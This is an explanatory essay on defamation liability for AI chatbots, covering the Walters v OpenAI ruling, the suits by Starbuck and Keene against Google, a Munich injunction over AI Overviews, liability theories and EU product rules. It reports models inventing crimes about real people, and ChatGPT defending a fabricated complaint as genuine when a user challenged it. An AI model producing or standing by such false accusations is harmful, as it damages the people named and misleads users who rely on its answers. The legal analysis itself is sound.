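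Emails and internal messages are better evidence of Google's intentions. They could show who read the letters and the posts on X, what they concluded and whether anyone proposed a fix. Google might also have kept the hidden instructions in use at the time, the guidelines for people who rated training answers, and any internal tests of how the models treated political figures. An instruction to disparage critics would support Starbuck's theory far better than Gemini's confession does. A record of engineers trying and failing to correct the outputs would be evidence against it.

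Controlled re-runs could test for bias in the outputs. The complaint includes one informal comparison: Bard argued for executing Starbuck but refused a similar request about "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The two responses could differ for many reasons, including a safety rule about members of Congress. A better experiment would ask identical questions about, say, 50 conservative critics of Google, 50 liberal critics and 50 equally well-known people who had never criticised the company. If the model falsely accused the conservatives far more often, that would be evidence of bias, but not that anyone at Google intended it, because the training text could have produced the same difference.

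An expert could also re-run the confession, by asking whether Google had engineered a bias against other people, including invented ones. How much a confession proves depends on how often the model would produce it if there were no such bias:

$$\frac{P(\text{bias} \mid \text{confession})}{P(\text{no bias} \mid \text{confession})} = \frac{P(\text{bias})}{P(\text{no bias})} \times \frac{P(\text{confession} \mid \text{bias})}{P(\text{confession} \mid \text{no bias})}$$

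Suppose the chance of an engineered bias is 1% before considering the confession. If the same prompts would produce a confession 60% of the time with the bias and 50% of the time without it, the confession raises that chance only to 1.2%. If the rate with the bias is still 60% but the rate without it is one in 1,000, the chance rises to about 86%. To estimate the confession rate with the bias, researchers would have to train a model to have it, as Betley and colleagues did with other tendencies. They could more easily approximate the rate without the bias by putting the same questions to models from companies that have no dispute with Starbuck.

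As with any disputed output, the expert would need the version of Gemini that ran in September 2025 and the full conversation that led to the confession.

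## What must a developer have known or done to be liable?

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google survived a motion at which the judge had to assume that his allegations were true. The suit by Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely described as an accused embezzler, reached a later stage, but in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. A year later a Munich court ruled against Google under a German rule that lets claimants stop a false statement without proving fault. Gaps in a developer's understanding of its model helped OpenAI in Georgia and counted against Google in Munich.

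### What ChatGPT wrote about Mark Walters

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over how his office had investigated it. Frederick Riehl edits a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board. He had already seen a press release about the suit when he asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened next. It is the defendant's account, but it relies on the chat logs and Riehl's sworn testimony.

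Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new chat and entered only the document's web address. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents online, which was true of the version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Riehl entered the address again, ChatGPT described an embezzlement case against an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. He asked once more, and it named the defendant as Walters. After a further request, it produced the supposed paragraph about him.

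The model could summarise the text when it was in the prompt, but given only an address, it had to guess or decline, and it declined only once. The address contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", and Walters was one of the foundation's spokesmen, so an association between him and the foundation is a plausible source of his name.

Riehl had been friends with Walters for more than a decade and knew Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. He searched for reports of the alleged embezzlement and found none. The case number in ChatGPT's answer belonged to an unrelated case. The foundation's head told him the story was "completely made up". When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it replied that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint" against Walters. Riehl published nothing about the story.

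The next day Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts again, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation. Two attempts are weak evidence that the error was rare. Even if it appeared in half of all such chats, two attempts would both miss it a quarter of the time.

### Why Walters lost

*One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) gives three independent grounds for the ruling: the output's meaning, OpenAI's lack of fault and the absence of damages.

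Judge Tracie Cason asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as stating actual facts. Her order, quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, describes a reader who had seen repeated warnings, had received "flat-out fictional responses" before, and was asking about a lawsuit that began after the model's training data ended. That reader would have checked the answer before believing it. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the test also allows the reader "time for reflection".

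OpenAI had made a similar argument in an earlier motion to dismiss (Lambert, *Defamation in the AI Age*). The court denied that motion in January 2024, according to Walters's brief to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County (2025). The argument succeeded only after Riehl testified about what he believed. His testimony did not entirely favor OpenAI, because he said that for a time he suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. OpenAI answered in a footnote that no reasonable user would have read the output that way.

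This ground depends on an unusually well-informed reader. A homeowner who read in an AI Overview that Wolf River Electric had settled with the attorney general had no court complaint to check it against. The blog points out that no lawsuit of this kind can succeed if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim. Adams held in Starbuck's case that Delaware law does not require a claimant to prove that recipients believed the statement.

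The court considered two kinds of fault, negligence and actual malice. Georgia law measures a publisher's care against the skill and experience normal in its profession. Claimants usually need an expert to establish that standard, and Walters did not call one. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, testified that the company had made extensive efforts to reduce hallucination, including fine-tuning its models with human feedback. He also said that all the major models could contradict a source they were summarising, that nobody could predict every way this might happen, and that it was not technically feasible to check each answer's accuracy as the model wrote it. The court accepted that OpenAI led the industry in trying to avoid such errors and gave weight to its warnings, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

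Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT because it knew the model would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability however careful the developer was, and that under it a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all".

Nobody contradicted White, so the court did not have to weigh competing evidence on precautions. The blog also notes a problem with judging a company by its industry's practice when that company largely sets the practice. OpenAI may always meet such a standard, while a smaller developer may struggle to. Leading the industry is also a poor measure of care if the whole industry is careless.

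Walters also failed to show actual malice. The court treated him as a public figure because his radio programme reaches 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the output before he sued, and he had never asked for a correction. OpenAI argued in its brief that it is "highly unlikely" that anyone could ever prove actual malice over a computer's output, but added that the court did not need to decide this.

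On damages, Walters conceded that he was claiming no harm, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" his lawsuit brought him. Georgia law bars punitive damages unless the claimant has first requested a retraction.

AEI (2025) welcomed the ruling because it encourages developers to warn users and to invest in reducing errors. It added that a suit against a newspaper would have been more likely to succeed if a journalist had repeated the falsehood in print. Such a suit would be little help to a person who loses a job or a customer because someone read the chatbot's answer directly.

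### A company that had received complaints

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that he told Google about its false claims soon after he found them. The allegations here and below are from the amended complaint he filed on 14 October 2026, as reported by Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI lawsuits.

| Date | Alleged claim in an AI Overview | Keene's complaints by then |
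|---|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | He is serving life without parole, later said to be for murdering three women | First complaint on 27 May |
| 15 June 2026 | He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Three, the last after 27 June 2025 |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" | The same three |
| 27 September 2026 | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" | The same three |
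| 28 September 2026 | He received a 10-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | The same three |

Keene says he never sold guns, never faced weapons charges and was never a kingpin. A life sentence for three murders and the name of a prison look like details from somebody else's record, so a likely cause is that the model conflated him with another person.

According to a January report in Mealey's (*Google*, 2026), Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts. This argument resembles the first ground in *Walters*. In September, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed part of the case to continue. The parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and he could not resolve that dispute on a motion to dismiss. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene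 has to prove actual malice.

The complaint alleges that Google privately apologised and called the statements an "unknown error" by its AI. If Keene can prove this, it would help him show that someone at Google knew the statements were false. It would also support Google's position that it did not understand what had caused them, but someone at Google could have known they were false without knowing why the AI produced them.

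Keene's complaints cover some later statements better than others. The statement about Butner repeats the claim of a life sentence, which he had objected to a year earlier. "Kingpin" is a different accusation, and Google would not learn that it was false from a complaint about a life sentence. Keene also has to show that his complaints reached the people responsible for AI Overviews, and not just a customer-service inbox.

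### Liability without fault in Munich

In January 2026 the search box on Google's German site suggested adding the word for "scam" after the name of a Munich publishing house. Users who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the company and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices", as translated in TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers. As with Wolf River, the model had apparently attributed one company's alleged conduct to another.

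The publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

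On 28 May the Munich regional court issued an injunction, published as LG München I (2026), that forbids Google from repeating eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. The injunction is provisional and awards no damages. The court applied a provision of the German civil code under which anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference can be ordered to end it, whether or not they were at fault.

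Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts generally require a search engine to act on a result only after learning of an obvious violation, because it cannot investigate every page it links to. The Munich judges treated AI Overviews differently because the overview had its own wording and structure, and it connected the publishers to businesses that none of the linked pages connected them to. Google could compare an overview with the linked pages without contacting their authors. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since no website had made the claim.

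Google also said that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement does not excuse the person who makes it, just as a newspaper can be liable for a false headline that the article inside corrects. It added that the overview carried no notice that it might be unreliable, so the judges did not decide what effect a prominent warning would have had. The ruling therefore differs less from *Walters* than it first appears.

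Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. But the outcome may not depend on that theory. The court considered the possibility that Google's duty to check began only when it received a complaint. It found that the publishers had complained twice, by email and through the form, and that Google had still not compared the overview with its sources.

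Google's limited control over its own system also counted against it. Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the disputed text no longer appeared. The court answered that, even on Google's account, nobody could be sure the algorithms would not generate the same claims again. Google could have made the injunction unnecessary by signing a binding promise to pay a penalty for any repetition, but it did not.

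The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave this less weight because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements free-speech protection.

Google announced an appeal, so the decision is not final. It said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. Other German rulings differ. PulseAugur's *Berlin court*, a brief summary on a news aggregator, describes a ruling that AI Overviews are a new format for search results and that Google lacks decisive control over them. A perfume company had objected to seeing its brand beside cheaper alternatives. That complaint did not involve a false accusation, so the two decisions could both stand, but they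 conflict on how much control Google has.

In a copyright case that is also under appeal, the Munich court LG München I (2025) held that a language model's operators are responsible for its outputs because they control the process. Responsibility may pass to a user who provokes an output, but not to one who enters a simple prompt. By this test, a user who accepts Google's suggested search would hardly be provoking the answer, but someone who spends an hour trying to get a chatbot to make an accusation might be.

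### When ignorance helps a developer, and when it does not

Until someone complains about a model's output, a developer can cite the limits of interpretability to defend itself against an allegation of actual malice, because engineers can't list the false claims that a model may generate about millions of people. Negligence, however, covers what a company should have found out. Walters's argument failed because it would have made the developer of any language model negligent. A narrower argument would identify a particular precaution that was available at the time, and show that a reasonable developer would have taken it and that it would probably have prevented the false claim.

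In Walters's own case, the precaution might have been simple. OpenAI knew that this version of ChatGPT could not open web pages. Software could have detected a request to summarise a link and repeated ChatGPT's initial refusal, however often Riehl asked. This would have required no understanding of the model's internal workings. For AI Overviews, software could similarly check whether the cited page mentions the company. That check would have flagged the law firm's article in the Munich case.

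The precautions are less certain for an accusation that a model invents from nothing. A claimant could point out that some leading models guess far less often than others, which suggests that developers have a choice. But a general improvement does not prove that a specific claim would have been prevented. A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not. If nothing else is known about the disputed claim, a precaution that removes 60% of false claims would probably have prevented it, while one that removes 30% probably would not have.

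White's evidence about real-time checking also dates from 2024. A claimant's expert could now dispute it by citing the probes that score claims as a model writes them, though a developer's expert could reply that no company has reported using such a probe in a public chatbot.

Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks they understand poorly. A company that never tests its chatbot on the names of real people avoids creating a record of what it knew. This protects it more against claims of actual malice than against claims of negligence, because failing to test may itself be careless. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the fact are not enough on their own, and proposes rules under which government bodies or independent experts make sure that developers investigate.

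Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024) share this concern in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, and ask whether developers could be liable for harmful outputs they find in their own tests. If so, developers would have a reason to pay for safeguards. In Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?*, Henderson says that holding the creators of general-purpose models liable "will not be so easy". The First Amendment and other statutory limits are obstacles. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless oppose blanket immunity, and want courts to consider which technical designs their rulings would encourage. A rule that excused a company only if it did not know about harmful outputs would encourage it to keep fewer logs.

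### Blocking a claim the developer cannot repair

In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued that once a company learns from a complaint that its model is making a specific false claim about someone, it should have to block that claim. He also supported letting private people who can prove harm sue over negligent design, such as failing to check whether a quotation exists before displaying it.

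In Reason (2025), he wrote that continuing to publish the claims about Starbuck after such notice might be enough to show actual malice. He added the condition that the statements reached people who might have been deceived, rather than people investigating the hallucination. This condition would have excluded Walters's claim.

This approach does not require the developer to understand the error. A company may be able to stop the chatbot from displaying the accusation even if it cannot remove the association from the model's weights. Not knowing the cause would then be a reason to block the output and would not excuse leaving it in place. The difficulty is deciding what to block and how much truthful speech to lose in the process.

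A simple calculation shows why a complaint matters so much. Let $p$ be the probability that an accusation is false, $h$ the harm it does if false, $v$ the value to readers if it is true, and $c$ the cost of running the block for one answer. Blocking does more good than harm when

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,v + c$$

The figures below are invented. A false accusation does $1,000 of harm, and the block costs $1 per answer. In the first two rows, a true accusation is worth $50 to readers. In the third, it is worth $5,000 because it concerns a candidate for office.

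| Situation | Probability that the accusation is false | Harm prevented | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has complained | 1% | $10 | $50.50 |
| A detailed complaint, and no public record of the accusation | 80% | $800 | $11 |
| A candidate's bare denial of a reported conviction | 30% | $300 | $3,501 |

The complaint in the second row changes the result, although the developer has learned nothing new about its model. The third row shows the danger of acting on every complaint, since people also object to true reports of their crimes. A company that faces damages for leaving a false claim online but no penalty for removing a true one will tend to remove both. Volokh's proposal therefore works best where the company can check the facts, as it can when an answer cites an article that does not exist.

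Checking takes staff time and a narrower block costs more to build, so a small developer may block a person's name altogether, with the same drawbacks as the block on "David Mayer". Courts could reduce these objections by asking developers to make reasonable efforts, such as promptly checking the sources, blocking the specific accusation and testing repeatedly, rather than to guarantee a result. The Munich publishers' case suggests that such a response is possible, since Google's later overviews distinguished the publishers from the other business.

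The developer of an open model could correct later versions and warn companies that use the old one, but each company would have to install its own filter.

### Section 230 and product liability

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a social media post therefore usually has to sue its author, not the platform. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cites both parts of the statute in its discussion of generative AI.

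Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect a developer whose chatbot invents a conviction, because the chatbot created the statement. OpenAI did not rely on the statute in its summary-judgment brief against Walters. Stanford HAI says more cautiously that some defendants could keep their immunity. Their defense would be strongest if the answer copied another site's false sentence word for word. Bing's summary of the two Battles falls between invention and copying, because the software created the falsehood by joining two accurate statements.

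The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, appears to spare claimants from having to prove what went wrong inside a model. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant shows that this is likely.

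However, the directive provides compensation only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for harm to a person's reputation or purely financial loss such as a cancelled contract. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became ill after a false accusation might try to use the directive. They would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot making such accusations is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.
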